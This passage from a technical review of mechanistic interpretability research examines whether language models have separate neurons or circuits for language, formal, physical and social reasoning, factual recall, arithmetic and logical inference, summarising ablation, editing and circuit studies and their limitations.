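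Language is the most clearly separated domain. Ablating language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20 points and barely changed scores elsewhere, while ablating other neurons hardly affected language, a pattern called a double dissociation. In a free-text example, Han and colleagues used a wider cutoff of 5 percent, set the neurons to zero, and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote fluent sentences with wrong conclusions.

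### How much do two tasks share?

Jaccard overlap understates how much two sets have in common, because the shared items count once in the union while the unshared items of both sets count too. If two sets have *n* neurons each and share *s*, the overlap is *J* = *s*/(2*n* − *s*). Solving for the shared part of each set gives:

*s*/*n* = 2*J*/(1 + *J*)

Two tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23 percent of their top neurons (an overlap of 12.9 percent), while tasks in different domains share about 6 percent (an overlap of 3.0 percent). If each task's top neurons were a random 0.1 percent of the model, two tasks would share only 0.1 percent of them.

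In Mistral-Small, the smallest of the six models, the top 0.1 percent is 1,311 neurons. The formula applied to that model's overlaps gives about 260 shared neurons for two tasks in the same domain and about 80 for two tasks in different domains. Two sets of 1,311 neurons chosen at random would share one or two.

Tasks in the same domain share roughly four times as many top neurons as tasks in different domains. But even within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains share nearly 60 times as many as expected by chance. The chance figure is somewhat too low because the top neurons of all domains are concentrated in the middle and later layers. If they all came from one third of the model, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.3 percent, still far below the 6 percent that tasks in different domains share.

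The averages also don't show whether a domain has a core set of neurons that all its tasks share. If three tasks have 100 top neurons each and every pair shares 23, all three could share the same 23, which would look like a module, or each pair could share a different 23, with no neuron common to all three. "Formal reasoning neurons" would be a reasonable name only in the first case.

### Would the grouping appear without reasoning?

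Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore reflect a question's topic rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

Han and colleagues first ran the procedure on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks (77 percent) but gets both versions right in fewer than 10 percent of pairs in each reasoning domain. This is below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gives the same answer to both versions. The procedure separated language from the other domains, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. When they left out the language tasks, most of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap disappeared.

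This shows that the questions don't produce the grouping in every model, but not that reasoning produces it in the larger ones. If a model's output barely changes when "won" is replaced with "lost", attribution patching has little effect to measure, so its scores may be mostly noise. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training as well as in reasoning ability. A stronger control would test a large model on questions that use the same vocabulary but require no inference.

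The second control uses the large models' results. Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in meaning, fed those similarities to the same clustering algorithm, and compared the groups with the four domains:

| Measure of similarity between tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
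| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

Meaning alone recovers about half as much of the grouping as the neurons do. In a regression that controlled for similarity of meaning, being in the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap. The coefficient for shared domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures of similarity, but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Much of the apparent effect of domain may therefore reflect the content of the questions, though not all of it.

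These comparisons used the prompts, not the answers. Arithmetic answers are numbers, many social answers are emotions, and most language answers are the correct form of a word. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, where neurons that help produce a particular type of word might be especially prominent. The verbal arithmetic tasks partly control for this, because "three" and "3" are different tokens. A similar check for social reasoning could ask for a number, such as how many of five people in a story feel angry.

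### Other cutoffs and other ablations

The choice of the top 0.1 percent is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.05 to 5 percent. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was statistically significant every time, but it shrank. In the table, the formula above converts their average overlaps into shares of each task's top neurons:

| Cutoff | Shared by chance (%) | Shared within a domain (%) | Shared across domains (%) | Ratio of the Jaccard overlaps |
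|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 17.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 5 | 24.7 | 18.5 | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues note, but at the 5 percent cutoff, tasks in different domains share 18.5 percent of their neurons, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. The excess suggests that many moderately important neurons serve several domains. Ablation results are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5 percent of neurons for one task lowered accuracy in other domains by nearly 17 points, compared with 2 points for the top 0.1 percent. Domains differ most in their few most important neurons and much less in the larger set of moderately important ones.

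The three methods of ablation gave the same pattern but drops of very different sizes. These are the drops in Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points, with the drop on other domains' tasks in brackets:

| Neurons ablated | Value from the altered question | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
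| Social | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Han and colleagues point out that inserting a value from the altered question pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas inserting an average value only removes information. So the large drops show how strongly these neurons can push the model towards wrong answers, but they are a poor guide to how much it depends on them. Removing the information in the physical-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other physical tasks by less than 2 points, presumably because the rest of the network could still produce most of the correct answers.

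### What the controls leave open

The evidence for a social domain is the weakest. Ablating a social task's neurons lowered performance on other social tasks four times as much as on tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant across the six models (p = 0.074). The effect on other social tasks also did not differ significantly from the effect of ablating other domains' neurons during social tasks (p = 0.146). With nine tasks and small effects, the experiment may have lacked the power to detect a real separation. In Qwen2.5-32B alone, replacing neurons with their average values gave significant results, but the drops were small, at 1.9 points within the social domain and 1.0 or less across domains.

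The main doubt about physical reasoning is that the neurons identified may respond to the prompt format. Seven of the nine tasks use the same template, which asks for the physical outcome, gives two solved examples and then presents a third case. Neurons that respond to the format of the examples could be important for all seven. Three of the social tasks also use two solved examples, so if format had a large effect, they should share unusually many neurons with the seven physical tasks. Physical reasoning does have the highest overlap with other domains (4.7 percent), which is consistent with a format effect, but an average over all tasks isn't enough to tell. It would help to know how well the neurons for the seven templated tasks predict those for the other two physical tasks, which use a different format.

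The logic tasks have a different problem. In three of the four, the two versions of a question have the same premises, and only the instruction changes, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" A neuron that works out what follows from the premises could do the same thing in both versions and so get an attribution score of zero. The neurons that score highly may be the ones that switch the choice when "right" changes to "wrong". The two physical tasks outside the template have the same weakness, since they swap words such as "easier" and "harder". Han and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about arithmetic, where changing a number changes the calculation, than about deduction.

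Measuring only at the last token also misses computation at earlier tokens. When a model processes "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class", it may infer at the word "class" that Wei should be proud, and attention heads can later carry this conclusion to the end of the prompt. The measurement would then miss the neurons that made the inference. Han and colleagues found that only language neurons were common in the early layers, and they suggest that models parse a question first and then pass the result to separate reasoning systems. That is plausible, but measurements at the last token cannot show where the model parsed the earlier words.

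All 46 tasks require an immediate answer. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A chain can combine calculation, recall and judgments about people, but this experiment did not examine whether activity switches between the four sets of neurons as the model writes it.

### Why did the two studies disagree?

Hanna and colleagues found almost as much overlap between formal and functional tasks as within each group, while Han and colleagues found more than four times as much overlap within a domain as across domains. The two results conflict less than they seem to.

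One explanation is the size of the components being compared. Hanna and colleagues treated each feed-forward block as a single node, and every block appeared in every circuit. They call this the "MLP backbone" (MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward block). If two tasks use different neurons in the same block, a comparison of blocks will count the block as shared. The backbone cannot be the whole explanation, though, because removing it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Their "neuron-level" analysis doesn't show whether tasks share hidden neurons either, because it examined the numbers that heads and feed-forward blocks output, not the hidden neurons inside the blocks.

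The cutoffs differ even more. A circuit has to include enough parts to perform the task almost alone, so it includes many that matter only moderately. Hanna and colleagues needed about a quarter of the model when they built circuits from whole components, while Han and colleagues kept one neuron in a thousand. At Han and colleagues' widest cutoff, 5 percent, same-domain overlap was 1.4 times cross-domain overlap. In Hanna and colleagues' main analysis, the formal tasks overlapped with one another about 1.4 times as much as with functional tasks. The ratios match partly by chance, because the first compares averages for neurons and the second compares medians for edges. But the match fits the idea that models combine a small specialised set of parts with a large shared one, and that each study mostly measured one of the two.

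The choice of tasks probably matters as well. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between a noun and a word like "this" or "those". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that agreement tasks share units, so high overlap among such tasks would be unsurprising. Hanna and colleagues' formal and functional tasks were more varied. Only two of the formal tasks tested agreement, and most of the functional tasks would not belong to any of Han and colleagues' reasoning domains.

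Model size is a further possibility, since the larger models had 3 to 60 times as many parameters as the smaller ones. Newer evidence suggests that small models can separate at least language from arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, published in October, applied Hanna and colleagues' method to five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks varied the format and the operation separately:

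- "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", with the instruction to calculate, had relatively similar circuits.
- "2 * 1 + 3" with the instruction to calculate and with the instruction to spell it out had less similar circuits, although the expression was the same.

The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the input. The comparison is less exact than it looks, because Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so a model asked to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" only had to write "two".

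They also tested a case where language and arithmetic might well share machinery. Working out that 2 * 5 comes first in "6 + 2 * 5" resembles working out which words belong together in "many students study". The circuit for each task performed the other poorly. Circuits for calculating also did not fully cover finding the first operation, so the models may not solve arithmetic problems by breaking them into ordered steps as people learn to do.

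Kisako and colleagues tested only the boundary between language and arithmetic, which is also the clearest one in Han and colleagues' data, so their results don't show whether physical and social reasoning are separate. Kisako and colleagues also warn against inferring that circuits are independent because they overlap little, since several tasks may depend heavily on a few shared edges. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the circuit for spelling out a sum could also calculate reasonably well.

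### Why might domains separate at all?

Nobody designed these six models to have specialised neurons. Han and colleagues argue that saving energy, one explanation for specialised areas in the brain, cannot explain their findings, since a transformer does the same amount of computation whichever neurons are active, and nothing in its training penalises activity. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy and saves some of it by having only a few neurons active at a time.

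They propose interference instead. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel might require deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning about motives and physical reasoning about a bullet's path, all while the model parses the sentence. If these computations used the same neurons, they could corrupt one another. Learning could also suffer, because adjusting a neuron to improve one skill may damage another skill that uses the same neuron.

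A single weight can illustrate the learning problem. Suppose arithmetic works best when the weight is 1 and social reasoning when it is 3, and the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value. Training on both equally moves the weight to 2, where the error on each task is 1. If the next batch of text is all arithmetic, the weight moves towards 1, and the error on social reasoning rises towards 4. With a separate weight for each task, both errors could be zero. But if both tasks worked best with the same value, sharing the weight would add no error, and practice on one task would help the other. On this account, tasks should share neurons when they need similar computations and use separate ones otherwise.

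Some evidence is consistent with the idea that interference drives the separation. Language has to operate alongside every kind of reasoning, so it should need the most protection from interference, and it is the most separate of the four domains. Han and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Katharina Dobs and colleagues in which networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate part for each. But Han and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that interference caused the separation they found. Superposition also weakens the argument about interference during processing, since features that are rarely active together interfere little, and a text about buoyancy seldom requires a judgment about guilt. One could test the explanation by training some small models on texts that often combine two kinds of reasoning and others on texts that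 rarely do. If interference during processing drives the separation, the models that see the combination more often should separate the two more.

Han and colleagues conclude from the resemblance to the brain that modularity may be a general solution for intelligent systems. Biologists similarly infer that echolocation solves a problem bats and whales share, because both evolved it. But bats and whales did so independently, whereas language models learn from what people write. If people tend to write about feelings and materials in different places, a model could pick up that division from its training text, even if a system that learned in some other way would divide reasoning differently.

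## Are factual recall, arithmetic and reasoning separate in a model?

Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic with logic in their four domains and left out factual recall. Researchers interested in memory mainly distinguish between what a model recalls from its training text and what it works out when asked. Arithmetic could fit either category, since a model could recall the sum of 36 and 59 if it appeared often enough in the training text.

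### Where a fact seems to be stored

In the usual view, feed-forward layers store facts and later attention heads combine them into an answer. This view grew out of a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues, who treated each neuron in a feed-forward layer as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights act as a key, which matches certain patterns in the text, and its output weights act as a value, which makes certain next words more likely. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported "knowledge neurons", which they could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken the model's expression of a particular fact. The same year, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward weight matrix.

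Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activity from the intact run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns. If it returns to 0.5, those layers have restored (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54 percent, of the lost probability. On average, restoring the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name had the largest effects, so Meng and colleagues edited there.

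Individual facts vary a lot around the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, can recall. Many appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 that ROME and its successor edit. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

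Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for a fact's location to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

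They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. Tracing finds where information is present during a run, which need not be the best place to change it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a model stores its facts, or anything else, at the edited location.

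### Disabling recall and reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for components that serve only recall or only reasoning. They set out five hypotheses: that layers specialise in one ability or the other, that attention heads do, that neurons do, that this specialisation appears across model families, and that disabling the components for one ability leaves the other intact.

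They used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the solver works out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Others stated two facts and asked for a conclusion. For example, one said that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and then asked which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues recorded activity at the last token of each prompt, picked out the components that differed most between the two kinds of question, and disabled them:

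| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Control set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This appears to be a double dissociation, which would be stronger evidence than most studies of recall offer. But it rests on only 30 questions of each kind. A drop of 15 percent is four or five questions, and a change of 2 percent is less than one, so the figures are presumably averages over repeated runs.

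The two kinds of question also differ in more than the need to reason. The question about the capital has six words, while the one about Paris and Europe has 17 and contains its own answer, so a model could get it right by copying "Europe". Fartale and colleagues report that 74 percent of heads and about a third of feed-forward neurons are selective for one kind of question. Prompts this different would probably produce many selective heads and neurons even in a model that used the same components for recall and reasoning.

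Their layer results also don't match their conclusion. They describe a hierarchy in which early layers handle recall and layers 17 to 27 handle multi-step inference. But when they checked which layers were consistently specialised, 15 layers between 3 and 25 favoured recall, and only layers 1, 2 and 18 favoured reasoning. They also didn't test their hypothesis about model families. The abstract refers to Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists the other two families as future work.

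### Recall inside an inference

Answering a question can require alternating between recall and inference. Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" takes two remembered facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers questions like this. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, that paper's graph of the computation shows the model first identifying that Dallas is in Texas, then predicting Austin from two active features, "Texas" and "say a capital".

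Lindsey and colleagues tested such graphs by changing the model's internal activity. For the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the activity that stood for "antonym" with activity for "synonym", and the model wrote "little" instead of "large". Similarly, if a researcher replaces Texas with California in the Dallas example, a model that uses the intermediate step should answer Sacramento, while one that had memorised Austin as the answer for Dallas should still answer Austin.

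This example consists of two lookups, with the result of one used as the input to the other, so it's hard to say where the inference is. Using Ma and colleagues' list, an annotator would probably record two steps of knowledge recall and perhaps one of inference, but the inference may not need its own component.

Two-hop questions also limit how a model can be organised. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a model that answers in a single token must look up the capital of Texas in a later layer than the one where it identifies Texas. Some facts must therefore be available in late layers as well as early ones. A model that used its early layers only for recall and its late layers only for reasoning could not answer unless it had memorised the combined fact.

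### Splitting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's weights without reference to any task. They then deleted one part and checked which abilities got worse.

The sorting depends on the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat. Earlier researchers had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a model that has learned a passage word for word tends to lose it when its weights shift a little. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the relation. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for 999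 other texts, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. Their averages are 0.1 and 2, so the direction that matters a great deal for one passage looks nearly flat, and the direction that matters a little for every text has the higher curvature.

Nobody can compute all the curvature of a model with billions of weights, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it with a method called K-FAC. For each weight matrix *W* it goes like this:

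1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens, and record the inputs to *W* and the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions in the inputs and the main directions in the gradients, with a strength for each: *μⱼ* for input direction *vⱼ* and *λᵢ* for output direction *uᵢ*.
3. Pair every output direction with every input direction. Each pair is one component of the matrix, its size in *W* is *uᵢ*ᵀ*W**vⱼ*, and its curvature is approximately *λᵢμⱼ*.
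4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they add up to a chosen share of the total. Set the rest to zero and rebuild the matrix.

If the output strengths are 8 and 2 and the input strengths are 5 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 40, 8, 10 and 2, which add up to 60. Keeping 60 percent of the total requires a curvature of at least 36. The first pair has 40, so it is kept and the other three are removed.

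Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training text. The ranking needs no labels or list of functions, unlike every method in the previous two sections. But the researchers used memorised passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete.

### Which abilities the edit damaged

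The edited model could complete only 3.4 percent of memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9 percent. Other abilities kept very different shares of their original scores:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual recall without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

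So arithmetic scores drop even more than recall scores, while logic scores hold up. The most convincing comparison for recall uses a single set of trivia questions. The model kept 83 percent of its original score when it had to answer from memory, and 95 percent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page.

For mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K's word problems dropped from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model's working matched the intact model's word for word until the final sum, which it gave as 220 instead of 260. The damage to pure calculation was also greater than the headline range suggests. On problems with several arithmetic operations in a row, the score fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, only 40 percent of its original value. Counting objects in a list also got much worse, though it would count as arithmetic under few of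 the published lists of functions.

A second edit that Merullo and colleagues tested makes it less likely that arithmetic is simply the first ability to fail when a model is damaged. Another group had developed this method, BalancedSubnet, to make models forget particular passages. It harmed the prediction of ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did, but lowered the score on multi-step arithmetic only to 27.2 percent and left GSM8K at 61.0.

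The evidence that logic survives is weaker than the table suggests, because a score near chance has little room to fall. The edited model scored 52 percent at telling valid arguments from fallacies, down from 54, but guessing would get about 50. On puzzles about who is lying, the intact model scored well above chance, at 82.4 percent, and the edited model scored 82.8. Scores on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent, but the example of this improvement that Merullo and colleagues print doesn't show better reasoning. The edited model got the right answer for "False or not (True) and False", but it evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, as the intact model had, and it also grouped the terms wrongly.

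Recall and arithmetic may still use different weights. The edit deletes every direction that few texts rely on, and facts may depend on some of these directions and arithmetic on others. The results for facts suggest that the split between flat and curved directions reflects how many texts use a direction rather than its function. Factual recall depends on both kinds. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarer relations in the dataset, fell by 78 percent of its original value, whereas accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

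Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised the problems, or exact calculation may need precise mechanisms that the model seldom uses for ordinary text. They don't choose between these explanations, and doing so requires looking at how models add.

### Adding 36 and 59

Two groups have studied arithmetic in overlapping sets of models. Both found that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position in the prompt, and that the middle and later feed-forward layers turn them into an answer. This fits the earlier suspicion that many "math heads" only move numbers. The groups disagree about what the feed-forward layers do to produce the answer.

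In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many respond to a simple pattern. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to features of a single operand, such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because each rule is unreliable alone, but together they usually single out one number.

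For 36 + 59, a bag with three rules might work as follows:

| Candidate | Sum is between 90 and 99 | Sum ends in 5 | Sum is odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 97 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To test this, they sorted the neurons by type of heuristic and zeroed one type at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95 percent, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the zeroed heuristic and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics presumably limited the drop.

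Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at the vectors that represent numbers. They found that a number's vector records its size along a line and also its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the angle 360° × *a*/*T*. To add two numbers, one adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock:

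| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. With a little noise, the period-100 circle gives a rough answer and the circles with shorter periods correct the last digit. If the model could read angles precisely, it would need only the period-100 circle and the line to rule out 195.

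To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's full vector, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, with one built from nine quantities (one for the line and two for each circle). On addition, the replacement restored the model's preference for the right answer 86 percent as well as the full vector did. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use them to produce the answer.

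Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One adds rough values, such as "40ish" and "60ish", and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The rough path can therefore be off by up to four without changing the answer.

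When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that the model learned its strategies in training and was not programmed with them. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which may not match how it learned to add. CogQA labels written steps, so "carry the 1" would count as mathematical calculation even if no component carried anything.

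### Do these accounts conflict?

For the most part they describe the same thing at different levels:

| Account | Level | Rough size of 95 | Last digit of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Single neurons | Neurons for a range of results | Neurons for a pattern such as "odd" |
| Rotation (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | Vectors that represent numbers | The line and the circle of 100 | The circles of 2, 5 and 10 |
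| Parallel paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Groups of features | The approximate path | The last-digit path |

A neuron that takes input from the circle of 10 will be most active for sums that end in certain digits, so its activity will look like a heuristic when plotted. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they may well have examined many of the same neurons.

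Researchers still disagree about whether a single rule covers all sums. A model that implemented the exact formula for rotation, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, would treat every pair of numbers alike. Nikankin and colleagues deny that models use any such unified algorithm, and say that circular features are only part of a larger collection. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models they studied use formulas of this kind, but they could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one, so many separate heuristics could still build the circular features for the sum.

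Mistakes also don't settle whether a model adds with an algorithm or a patchwork of heuristics. GPT-J gets only 80.5 percent of two-digit additions right, which is poor for an algorithm but could result from noisy angles. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but that these neurons promoted the correct answer less strongly. If the errors came from gaps in the patchwork, the problems it got wrong should have had fewer matching neurons.

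Both accounts also depend partly on the researchers' choices. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by inspecting plots and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60 percent, which let them classify 91 percent of the important neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

### What "arithmetic" names

Neither account identifies a single mechanism for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for one operation, such as addition, were not important for the other three, so they analysed a separate circuit for each operation. The circles work best for addition and subtraction. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the nine-quantity version of a number restored only 66 percent as much as the full vector, and a generic summary of the same size did better. This is compatible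 with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic tasks share neurons, because the operations share some neurons but not all.

A transformer can use one mechanism for several operations if it is trained in a way that favors this. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. But it started with those parts, whereas a general language model has to develop its arithmetic while learning everything else.

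Whether arithmetic is partly recall depends on what counts as a memory. Llama3-8B probably doesn't store each sum separately, because it has only about 3,200 important neurons for addition and there are hundreds of thousands of sums with results up to 1,000. It could easily store the last digit of the sum for each pair of digits, since there are only 100 pairs. The heuristic neurons also work the way Geva and colleagues thought stored facts do, with a key that matches a pattern and a value that favours certain outputs, but they store rules about numbers rather than whole sums.

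This may explain the curvature results. A rule that applies only to results between 150 and 180 is no use for most text, so the weights behind it should have low curvature on average, like those behind a rare fact. This link is a guess, because Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 and did not look for heuristics in what they deleted. One could check whether the edit mainly removes the neurons' narrow rules and leaves the circles intact.

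These findings about addition all concern sums that the model answers immediately, mostly with numbers that are single tokens. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers digit by digit, so it must also assemble the digits, and a model that writes out a long multiplication also has to plan and copy. A researcher looking for one "arithmetic component" in all these cases should expect at most partial overlap. "Finding the last digit of a sum" matches something in the model much more closely, but none of the psychologists' lists include it.

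## Is there a separate mechanism for logical inference?

The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues hurt arithmetic far more than logic, but several logic scores were too close to chance to show much. Other researchers have looked directly for the part of a model that judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Take the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink". A second premise can affirm or deny either half of the rule, which gives four arguments:

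| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

The second and third arguments are invalid because the rule allows a desk to be pink without being cool. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so replacing "cool" and "pink" with nonsense words doesn't change which arguments are valid. A mechanism for logic should therefore work for any subject matter.

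### Finding the smallest sufficient subspace

In September 2026, Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for such a mechanism in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Their minimal viable subspace method searches one layer at a time for the subspace of lowest rank that preserves performance on a task when they remove everything outside it. They change the residual stream at every token position like this, and let the later layers run normally:

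*h* → *μ* + *UU*ᵀ(*h* − *μ*)

Here *h* is the residual stream at one position, *μ* is its average over neutral text, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The formula keeps the part of the deviation from the average that lies in the subspace. Ablating the subspace removes that part and keeps the rest of the deviation.

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, with an average of (10, 10) and a current value of (14, 12). The subspace is the diagonal along which both numbers change equally. The deviation from the average, (4, 2), splits into (3, 3) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it. Retaining the subspace gives (13, 13), and ablating it gives (11, 9).

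To find *U*, they leave the model's weights fixed and adjust the subspace until the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt match those of the intact model as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Because the target is the intact model's output, the method requires no correct answers and no list of logical variables.

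The search gives only an upper bound on the rank, since it may miss a smaller solution. In layers 6 to 14 of Qwen3-8B, it at first did no better than picking between the two answers at random. Kean and Boix-Adsera link this to a single coordinate, out of 4,096, that carries 99.98 percent of the variance. At layer 6, they solved the problem by fixing two coordinates in the subspace before searching.

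Their 10,720 arguments combine 14 phrasings with eight forms, the four above each with an ordinary or a negated rule ("then it is not pink"). They prompt the model to answer 1 for a valid argument and 2 for an invalid one.

### What one or two dimensions can do

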